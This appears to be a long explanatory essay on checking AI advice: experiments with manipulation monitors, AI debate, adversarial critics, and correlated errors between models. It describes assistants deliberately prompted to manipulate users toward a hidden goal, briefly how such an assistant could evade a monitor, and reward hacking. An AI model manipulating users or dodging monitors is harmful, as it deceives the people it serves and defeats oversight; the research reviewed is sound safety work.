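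After the assistant's third reply, people with DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might influence the reader and gave the hidden incentive behind it. A summary showed the count for the whole conversation. People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points toward the assistant's goal, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The researchers had chosen statements that produced large shifts in earlier work, so 15.3 points may be more than a typical conversation would produce.

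DISARM took its disclosures from a plan that the hostile assistant had to write before each reply, choosing at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, so no second model had to detect them. Smith and colleagues chose this design to measure the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. The 78% is therefore an estimate of the effect of warnings when detection is as accurate as the assistant's own account of its plan, which a broker's chatbot will not provide.

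They had first tried an independent detector. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and a language model labelled the same replies. The team measured agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, and the model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11, barely better than chance.

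This seems to conflict with the other two experiments, where ordinary language models produced useful warnings, but the tasks differed. The DISARM detector had to identify tactics from a list of 17 in conversations that the researchers had deliberately made subtle, and human labellers struggled with them too. AI Watchdog looked for five patterns that the chatbot had been instructed to display. The monitor built by Wachowiak and colleagues didn't need to name a tactic, because it could compare a request with the facts of the task. It is probably easier for a model to find that Fund C costs twelve times as much as Fund A than to decide whether a paragraph about Fund C contains a "scarcity appeal". No experiment has yet compared the two approaches directly.

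DISARM was also not tested with an honest assistant. Everyone in the study talked to the manipulative one, so there could be no false alarms, and we cannot tell from the results whether people were resisting bad advice or would have distrusted sound advice too. The ratings hint at a more general distrust. People with DISARM thought the assistant was less capable as well as less ethical and less sincere, though its hidden motive doesn't really support a lower opinion of its ability.

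### Recognising steering and resisting it

The experiments suggest that warning people about steering, their noticing it, and their resisting it are less closely connected than one would expect.

In the AI Watchdog study, 80% of participants flagged nothing, although a button for flagging suspicious messages was available throughout. The dismissible warnings changed what people chose, but people who saw them flagged almost the same amount as people without help. They were also no more likely to say afterwards that manipulation had been present. Perhaps they saw no point in flagging a message they had just been warned about, but that wouldn't explain their later answers about manipulation.

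The briefings, by contrast, produced the most flags and a smaller fall in compliance, though neither change was statistically significant. Among all participants, those who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more messages but followed just as many steered suggestions. Participants flagged claims to human feelings or memories most often, at 14%, but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that accompanied them. They flagged 4% of flattery and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a consumer experiment in which people who correctly identified an assistant's steering often chose the promoted product anyway.

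The DISARM results support the same conclusion. At the end of the study, the researchers told everyone that the assistant had been manipulating them and what it had wanted. This lowered people's trust in the assistant's intentions a good deal more than it lowered their willingness to act on its advice. Among people who had not had DISARM, the average intention to act on at least some of the advice fell only from 4.2 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, though some of the advice may have been worth keeping.

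Even when users could see the tags, they did not resist in 40.5% of their messages. They disputed the content of the advice about six times as often as they challenged the assistant's motives. Users who resisted less often also moved further toward the assistant's goal, but people who were easier to persuade may simply have argued less.

Smith and colleagues observe that a person can learn of manipulation without learning what to do about the advice, which may explain why someone would see the steering and still follow it. The saver who discovers that the broker earns more from Fund C still has three funds to choose from and may not know how to compare them. Unlike a correction to a false news story, which supplies the true version, a "brand bias" label doesn't identify the better fund. This favours warnings that include something to do, such as the monitor's instruction to one participant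 to stick to the calculations.

The more puzzling finding is that people resisted steering without recognising it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a similar result from an exercise in which people played a language model being trained. The exercise made them less likely to be persuaded by AI, but neither their self-reported knowledge of AI nor their trust in it accounted for the change. A bark may simply interrupt people, giving them a moment to look at the hotel ratings for themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that a light warning works through quick judgement while a written reply competes for the attention people need to examine the message. They did not measure attention.

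Users cannot reliably report whether they were steered, so they probably can't report whether a monitor helped. Evaluations of a monitor should therefore measure users' decisions. A monitor that changes people's choices without their noticing could also steer them itself.

### How far the three results agree

| | Wachowiak and colleagues | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
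| Outcome | Final decision matched the hidden goal | Share of steered suggestions followed | Movement toward the hidden goal on a 100-point belief scale |
| Result | 65.4% to 30.4% | 71.7% to 53.7% | 15.3 to 3.3 points |
| Source of the warnings | A model reading the conversation | A model reading the conversation | The hostile assistant's own plan |
| Conversation | Short role-plays with a best answer | Everyday tasks with scripted manipulation | Advice on a topic the participant picked |
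| False alarms | Good decisions with honest assistants fell by 8.6 points | About 4 per person in 28 turns | None possible |

The percentages can't be used to rank the three systems. DISARM's 78% describes how far beliefs moved on average, and a belief can move 15 points without changing what a person does. The hotel and fund choices are closer to what the saver cares about.

Only AI Watchdog's results allow a direct count of mistaken warnings. In the group with dismissible warnings, the detector missed about 1.3 of the ten scripted dark patterns and flagged about 4.1 other turns. Each person therefore saw about 13 warnings, roughly a third of which were false alarms according to the script. The chatbot could also produce dark patterns that weren't in the script, but human coders found them in only 2% of the supposedly neutral turns, so most of the extra warnings were mistakes. The detector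 agreed with the script 92% of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80% of the time in the experiment.

All three teams recruited paid participants, who did not actually stay in the bad hotel or lose their savings. This could bias the results in either direction. People with real money at risk might examine the advice more carefully and need the monitor less, or they might take its warnings more seriously. Each experiment also lasted a single session, in which manipulation was frequent and warnings were often right. Someone who had used a monitor for six months with a mostly honest assistant would have learned that the monitor's warnings were usually wrong, and might have stopped reading them.

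None of the experiments tested a monitor against an assistant that was trying to evade it. An assistant that expected a monitor could stop using urgency and guilt, make only true statements and avoid mentioning Fund A.

### Whether the warning needs a watcher

People who know that a second model is checking for manipulation may become suspicious whatever it reports. If that suspicion explains most of the protection, a sentence at the top of the chat could replace the second model.

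The best evidence for this comes from political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 people, in which warnings about AI reduced a chatbot's persuasive effect by 48.1%. General warnings did about as well as specific ones. The proportional reduction is close to the monitor's result in the four decisions, where the hostile assistant's success fell by 54%, but the resemblance proves little because political attitudes differ from choices between funds. The experiments do show that a warning can have a large effect without a second model reading the conversation.

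In the AI Watchdog study, the two groups that got a briefing but no live warnings followed about 60% of the steered suggestions, compared with 53.7% for the group with dismissible warnings. That gap of about six percentage points was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a watching model adds any protection beyond a briefing.

Some results support this view. In the book experiment, a general warning and "Sponsored" labels together had little effect on what people bought. In the COAX-Bench simulations, the hostile assistant's success was 23 points lower when the monitor could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk. But the simulated users followed advice far more closely than people do, and Wachowiak and colleagues say the finding still needs testing on human users.

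Honest assistants lost 8.6 points while hostile ones lost 35, but this difference doesn't quite show that the monitor did more than make people suspicious of everything. Participants had the facts of each task in front of them, so a suspicious person who ignored the assistant and relied on those facts would often reach the right answer, which was also the honest assistant's answer. Hostile assistants would therefore lose more points than honest ones from general suspicion, even if every warning were useless.

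Comparing people who get real warnings with people who get warnings at random turns from a sham monitor would help separate the explanations. None of the three experiments with people included a sham-monitor group. Until one does, a saver with no monitor can reasonably start with a free reminder to check the fees before acting on any recommendation.

### A different model or a different company

The argument from incentives depends on the checker having no stake in the hidden goal, and people often take that to mean the checker must come from another company. The four-decision experiment does not test whether it must, because both the hostile assistant and the monitor were Gemini models. The assistant's goal came from its written instructions, so a second copy of the same model without those instructions would have had no reason to promote the fund with the high broker fee.

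AI Watchdog used Meta's Llama to read the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but included no OpenAI monitor for comparison. In one set of COAX-Bench simulations, small monitors from seven model families watched hostile assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and every monitor reduced the assistants' success. The published comparison ranks the monitors overall and doesn't give separate results for pairings in which the monitor and assistant came from the same company.

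When a deployer has put a hidden goal in the assistant's prompt, the evidence suggests that a second model outside the deployer's control can help, even if the same developer trained both models. A goal that entered during training is harder to catch, because the developer's other models might share it and fail to flag the advice. All three experiments gave the assistant its hidden goal or dark patterns through instructions, so they didn't test goals that come from training.

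## The view that models should argue and the person should judge

A monitor interrupts only when it detects a problem, and a reviewer of a finished answer may approve it too easily. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly, so a checker that reads a confident case for Fund C may praise it and suggest only a small correction. Supporters of debate want the second model to look for faults from the start. In a debate, two models take opposite sides and each tries to win. The person, whom researchers call the judge, decides which has the better case.

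Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. The developer would reward whichever debater convinced the judge. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, at least when the opponent is equally capable. A judge who could not find the flaw in an expert's argument might still recognise it once the opponent pointed it out. The paper reports only one experiment, a basic one with images of handwritten digits, and leaves open whether debate would work in ordinary language with human judges.

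"AI safety via debate" proposes training models through debates that they win or lose. A saver who tells two chatbots to argue gets only part of this, because the chatbots are just following an instruction. The recent experiments with human judges also used prompted models, so they test the debate format more than the incentive to win.

### A debate about Fund C

Suppose the saver asks one model to argue for Fund C and another to argue for Fund A, gives both models the funds' documents, and limits each turn to 100 words. The first model opens with Fund C's long record and well-known manager. The second replies that the funds hold the same shares, so the manager has little to decide, and that at 5% growth Fund C would leave the saver nearly £12,000 worse off.

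In the next round, the first model argues that the fee is not the whole cost, because a cheap fund can follow its list badly. This is a fair point that the saver might not have thought of. The second model replies that if Fund A's shares grow by 5% a year, Fund C's would have to grow by about 6.2% a year for thirty years to leave the saver equally well off. It adds that the saver could look up both funds' published returns after charges to see whether anything like that has happened.

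If the first model had falsely claimed that Fund C beat Fund A by two points a year, its opponent could expose the lie with one document. The first model would then have to explain the document away, probably with another false claim that its opponent could check. This works only if the opponent can find the relevant fact and the saver can verify it. In a dispute over an obscure tax rule, the saver might have to go by which model sounded more convincing.

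### Experiments with people as judges

Early results depended heavily on who could see the evidence. Researchers often used a reading test in which the debaters had a long text and the judge did not. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges on this test, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. A single adviser had the opposite effect, because judges agreed more with a stronger adviser whether or not it was right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge hadn't seen.

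*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models in place of human judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the researchers assigned the adviser a right or wrong answer at random. But when the judge already had all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

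Three newer experiments measured people's accuracy with and without opposing arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as how well home-made masks filter viruses. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. The judges could question the debaters, which ran on GPT-4o and had scientific sources that the judges could not see. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

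In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no private sources. Both sides ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and argued about developments in science and technology that are little known to the public. Each judge read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, including one with a single adviser.

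Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use, because their assistant was usually right and the participants knew it. 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For each person, the model's direct answer was right on three out of four questions. Half of the participants first read an argument for each of the two possible answers.

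| Experiment | What the judges had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser, right about half the time | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser, for or against the truth | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Assistant and arguments for both answers | 55% (both groups together) | 73% |
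| Recchia and colleagues | Assistant only | 55% (both groups together) | 69% |

Debate's gains in the first two experiments were statistically significant. The gap between Recchia's two groups was not significant, and both groups did slightly worse than the assistant's own 75%. Among the sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment, debate's 4.7-point lead over the single adviser was also not significant.

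Comparing debate with a single adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time favors debate, since most real assistants are right more often than that. In the detailed results from Rahman and colleagues, judges with a single adviser ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong, compared with 70% after a debate. On those numbers, debate leads to better decisions only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough, because people would presumably trust an adviser more if they knew it was reliable.

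It does fit what Recchia and colleagues found, though. With an assistant that was right 75% of the time, arguments for both answers made no clear difference overall, but they did help in the cases where the assistant was wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned. Even so, people in the two groups combined reached the right answer in only 72 of 192 such cases, and in 20 of those the assistant had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The saver would therefore gain most from a debate when there is a particular reason to doubt the assistant, for example because a broker supplied it.

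Carro and colleagues' result is encouraging about people who start out wrong, but a final score of 57.6% is still poor. The percentages correspond to a group of 92 people, which is too small to distinguish that score from chance. Confidence helped predict who was right. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 27.6% of the pool. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

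Language models did much better on the same questions. Without any debate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 84.9% correctly and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 92.9%. On factual questions like these, a saver would probably do far better to ask a good model a blind question than to judge a debate between two. Debate is more useful when the saver doesn't trust any one model to answer honestly.

Letting a model decide without testing it first is also risky. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, the small model that did well as a monitor in the COAX-Bench simulations, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

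### What critics find and what they invent

An adversarial critic is a shorter form of debate, in which the assistant's recommendation is one side and the checker argues the other. OpenAI tested trained critics on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew of at least one real fault in each piece. The contractors then ranked the critics' comments and marked invented bugs and trivial complaints. Longer critiques were more likely to contain both. A critic asked for every possible objection to Fund C would probably produce invented and trivial objections too.

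Elasky and colleagues report more recent results on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They paired a stronger model, which wrote and defended an answer, with a weaker model that judged it. They then added a critic that could agree with the answer or dispute it. In three of the five pairings, the critic cut the rate at which the judge approved wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected right answers about as often as before.

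In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it seems to have made the judge less careful. Without a critic, the judge in one of these pairings worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. A person could easily do the same with a fluent objection, and the saver who reads that Fund C is overpriced still needs to look at the fee table. But all the judges in this experiment were models, so we don't know how often people would do this.

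These results partly answer the complaint that a critic told to object will object to good advice. The critics were free to agree, and when they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers and less often invented faults. But approving wrong answers is the failing that made people want a critic. Anyone who writes the critic's instructions has to accept more of one mistake to get less of the other. The sample prompt for Fund C, which lets the critic admit that its case is weak, is a sensible compromise.

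*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that human devil's advocates often argue half-heartedly for views they don't hold. Models may do something similar. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to stick to a consistent line, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward a shared position. That drift would spoil an experimental debate, but a saver might learn something from it. If a model told to defend Fund C soon concedes that the fee is hard to justify, the concession is some evidence against the fund.

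### When the better persuader is wrong

Debate is a poor way to find the truth if winning an argument has little to do with being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate test with real money, they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. Most of the effect on political views wore off within five to ten months, but someone persuaded to buy a fund may already have bought it by then.

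The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from giving more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing false claims, and their sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

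But each of those conversations had only one persuader. In a debate, the opponent can be just as persuasive, and the results from Khan and colleagues suggest that persuasive skill then helps the judge. The saver has more reason to worry about an uneven debate, such as one where the assistant has already sent several pages in favour of Fund C and the objection to it is short.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric still sways readers who see both sides. They asked 369 people to name the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two models, one of which accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding professional jargon or faulty logic, or using early information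 to anchor the reader. The rewriting moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Because they left the other side's speeches unchanged, the opponent never answered the rewritten argument. The experiment shows that presentation affects judges, but a live opponent might have exposed some of the tricks. Recognising the tricks may also help, since the 30% of participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

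Speaking order may matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so part of that gap may be because some stories were easier than others. To address this, Carro and colleagues had both sides write each round at the same time, then swapped the order in which they appeared.

A saver can give both sides the same word limit and look first for claims that a document could confirm or refute. Among the participants who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. People who focus on evidence may be better judges anyway, so telling others to focus on it might help less than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues warn that just showing users competing arguments would not necessarily make the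 users harder to persuade. That seems right for an app that shows two polished essays and leaves the reader to pick a winner.

### Decisions with no correct answer

The debate experiments all used questions with known correct answers. The idea that lies are harder to defend than the truth is much less useful for the many personal decisions that have no such answer. Whether the saver should lock money away for thirty years or keep it for a house deposit depends on what the saver wants, and two models could argue about it indefinitely without either saying anything false. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, which is about novice designers, notes that research on artificial devil's advocates has concentrated on tasks with verifiable answers.

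Supporters can reply that such decisions still contain factual questions. The saver can find out how large a deposit would have to be, or what it costs to withdraw the money early, and a debate may raise those questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which the models cooperate, rather than compete, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. The saver could similarly ask two models to list the disputed facts separately from the choices that depend on the saver's own priorities.

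Even so, a debate between two options can leave out a third. If one model defends investing and the other defends a house deposit, both may fail to mention splitting the money or paying off high-interest credit card debt. A critic with no assigned side is freer to mention such options, so it may be better for open-ended decisions.

### When one critique is enough

Debates take time to read and judge. Each session in the COVID-19 experiment lasted about 11 minutes, and participants in the experiment with the mostly correct assistant spent about seven minutes on each question. Some people doubt the effort is worthwhile. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which tested an AI devil's advocate in group discussions, one participant said that if the outcome would be the same, deciding without the AI took less energy.

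Most of the benefit may come from the first objection. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge only the answer and the critic's opening speech, accuracy barely changed in the three pairings where the critic had helped. The judge reached the same verdict as with the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. These were coding and logic problems, where a judge can often test an objection directly, so the finding might not carry over to advice about a career or a relationship.

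Rebuttals may be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models using a solution, a critique and a rebuttal. This reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to win approval without doing the task properly. That could give developers a reason to run full debates even if their users rarely need them.

For the saver, a single critique is probably enough when the critic knows the subject better than the saver does and its main objection is easy to check. The objection that Fund C costs twelve times as much as Fund A is easy to check because the charges are in the funds' documents, and no rebuttal could change them. If the critic claimed that Fund A had followed its list badly for years, the saver might not know where to look. The assistant should then get one chance to reply and name a document that would settle the matter.

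## The view that a second model is not an independent witness

A debate about Fund C helps the saver only if at least one of the models can identify what is wrong with it. Sceptics doubt this happens as often as people assume. Rival companies train their models on much of the same public text, by similar methods, and with human raters who tend to like similar answers. If much financial writing online treats a famous manager as a good reason to pay more, two models from different companies may both have learned that Fund C is a sensible choice.

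On this view, two models that agree are like two witnesses who read the same newspaper report before they spoke to the police. The second statement adds some evidence, but much less than one from somebody who hadn't read the report. A sceptic can accept that a second model catches some mistakes and still object to treating its agreement as confirmation.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots existed. Some proposed N-version programming for critical systems, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail once in a thousand runs, both would fail together only once in a million runs if their failures were independent.

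In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

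Six of the students' programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. The researchers don't state the second number, but it follows from their test statistic. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

In a preliminary analysis, every fault shared by more than one program appeared in programs from both universities. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the program rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and other students handled only one of these cases. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as other students.

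Knight and Leveson offered two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. Or testing may remove the unusual faults and leave those that come from common misconceptions. They also said their result applied to one small program and showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

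Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. The researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, also called the independence assumption "problematic" in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

### What a correlation does to the check

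Suppose the assistant is wrong on a share *e*₁ of questions and the checker on a share *e*₂. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a share *e*₁*e*₂. To measure how far they depart from this, give each model a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right. The error correlation *r* is the correlation between the two lists of scores. By definition, that is the amount by which the share of joint errors exceeds *e*₁*e*₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a list of ones and zeros is √(*e*(1 − *e*)), so

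P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors have correlation *r*, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09*r*. Dividing by 0.1 gives the share of the assistant's errors on which the checker is also wrong. That share is 10% when *r* is 0 and 55% when *r* is 0.5, so the checker would catch 90% of the assistant's errors in the first case and 45% in the second.

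The table shows the effect for two models that are each wrong 10% of the time. The last two columns assume a choice between only two answers.

| Error correlation | Assistant's errors on which the checker is also wrong | Questions on which the two disagree | Chance that an answer both give is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 9% | 6.0% |
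| 0.8 | 82% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The checker's accuracy also matters. A checker that is wrong on 2% of questions can share at most a fifth of the errors of an assistant that is wrong on 10%, even if the assistant also gets all of those questions wrong. (For such a pair, *r* can't go above about 0.43.) A saver who can find a much more accurate checker can therefore worry less about how similar it is to the assistant.

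With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong and still disagree. The assistant might recommend Fund C while the checker prefers Fund B, which costs four times as much as Fund A. Both are wrong, but their disagreement gives the saver a reason to look at the fees. The formula counts this as a joint error, just as Knight and Leveson counted any test on which two programs failed, whether or not their wrong outputs matched. The formula therefore understates how often comparing the answers would alert the saver to a problem.

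### How many opinions a panel contains

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out what dependence does to larger groups in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They asked how many independent sources would be as informative as *n* dependent ones. Suppose each of *n* estimates has an error variance *v* and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

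*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

At a correlation of 0.5, three models are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so no number of models with that correlation would be worth more than two independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) examined the formula in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* and write that an extra correlated expert usually adds very little.

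Human experts have the same problem. Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that experts often work from the same facts and have similar training. They cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. That figure measures how closely their opinions matched, though, so it would be high even if everyone were right. They also cite a 1978 result by Hogarth that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation helps more than adding one who is merely the most accurate person available.

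The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates, but a panel choosing a fund votes rather than averages. The formula also uses only the correlations between pairs, which may not be enough to predict how often a whole panel fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the share predicted from the pairwise correlations. That multiple is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and Chen puts it between 1.7 and 3.4.

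When all the models are wrong, no vote or choice among their answers can be right. In a further test with graduate-level science questions, Chen removed the multiple-choice options and found that 12.7% of the questions were ones on which every model tested failed. With a list of options, at least one model in a large pool may well guess correctly. Most requests for advice don't come with a list, so the risk that all the models fail may be higher than on multiple-choice tests.

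### How alike the models' mistakes are

The sceptics' case depends on how large *r* is. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with results for 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%. Random choice would have given 12.7% there, because most of the questions had ten options.

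More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher when the models had the same developer. The developer mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where having the same one added 6.6 points and the same increase in accuracy added about 1.4.

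Models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. On those questions, a saver who consulted both would almost always have received the same wrong answer twice.

The researchers also had some models grade other models' answers, which is close to what a reviewer does. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself. When a grader made the same mistake as the model it was grading, it marked the wrong answer as correct.

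According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about capable models in *Great Models Think Alike* (2025). Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions just because both are right, so Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson's idea about testing may help explain this. As developers remove the mistakes peculiar to their own model, a larger share of those left may be mistakes that every model makes.

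Some of the agreement may have little to do with shared training, because a plausible enough wrong option will mislead even models that have nothing in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the wrong options on each question. The distinction matters to someone who wants to know why models fail together, or whether different training would help, but it makes no practical difference to the saver whose two models both wrongly chose Fund C.

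The 60% figure matters because a checker can also expose an error by giving a different wrong answer. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 questions in 100, with an error correlation of 0.5. Of the 10 questions the assistant gets wrong, the checker gets an average of 4.5 right. If two wrong models give the same answer 60% of the time, the checker gives a different wrong answer on another 2.2 and repeats the assistant's mistake on 3.3. The models then disagree on about two-thirds of the assistant's errors, compared with 45% when there are only two possible answers.

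### Measurements on newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that were current in the summer of 2026. Each model judged which of two responses to a prompt was better, and the researchers compared its choices with the dataset's recorded answers. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench dataset, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). By Clemen and Winkler's formula, the three were worth 1.41 independent judges.

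If two models each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second would be wrong on about 60% of the first one's errors and catch about 40%. A majority vote of the three models scored 93.3%, while single judges averaged 92%. On 300 pairs from another dataset, about the safety of responses, the vote scored 68% and single judges averaged 71%.

Choosing a second model from another company made little difference. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Chen found only a small advantage from mixing model families in a pool of 15. On a mixture of standard tests, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the gap was only 0.02.

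These figures may overstate how often the models share a mistake. A judge with an 8% error rate is wrong on only about 32 of 400 pairs. If the recorded answer was wrong for a dozen of them, good judges would all have been marked wrong on those pairs for answering correctly. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors barely affected their estimate for smaller models, but those models made many more mistakes, so a few bad labels mattered less. Since the judges had only two options, any two judges who were both wrong also had to give the same answer.

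The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between leading models and small ones that anyone can download. Following Hogarth's advice, one might therefore add a small model as the checker. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time on a two-way choice. The formula gives a rough idea of the consequences for an assistant with an 8% error rate:

| Checker | Share of the assistant's errors it catches | Objections to sound answers, per 100 questions |
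|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (92% accurate, *r* = 0.56) | 40% | about 3 |
| A small model (66% accurate, *r* = 0.07) | 55% | about 30 |

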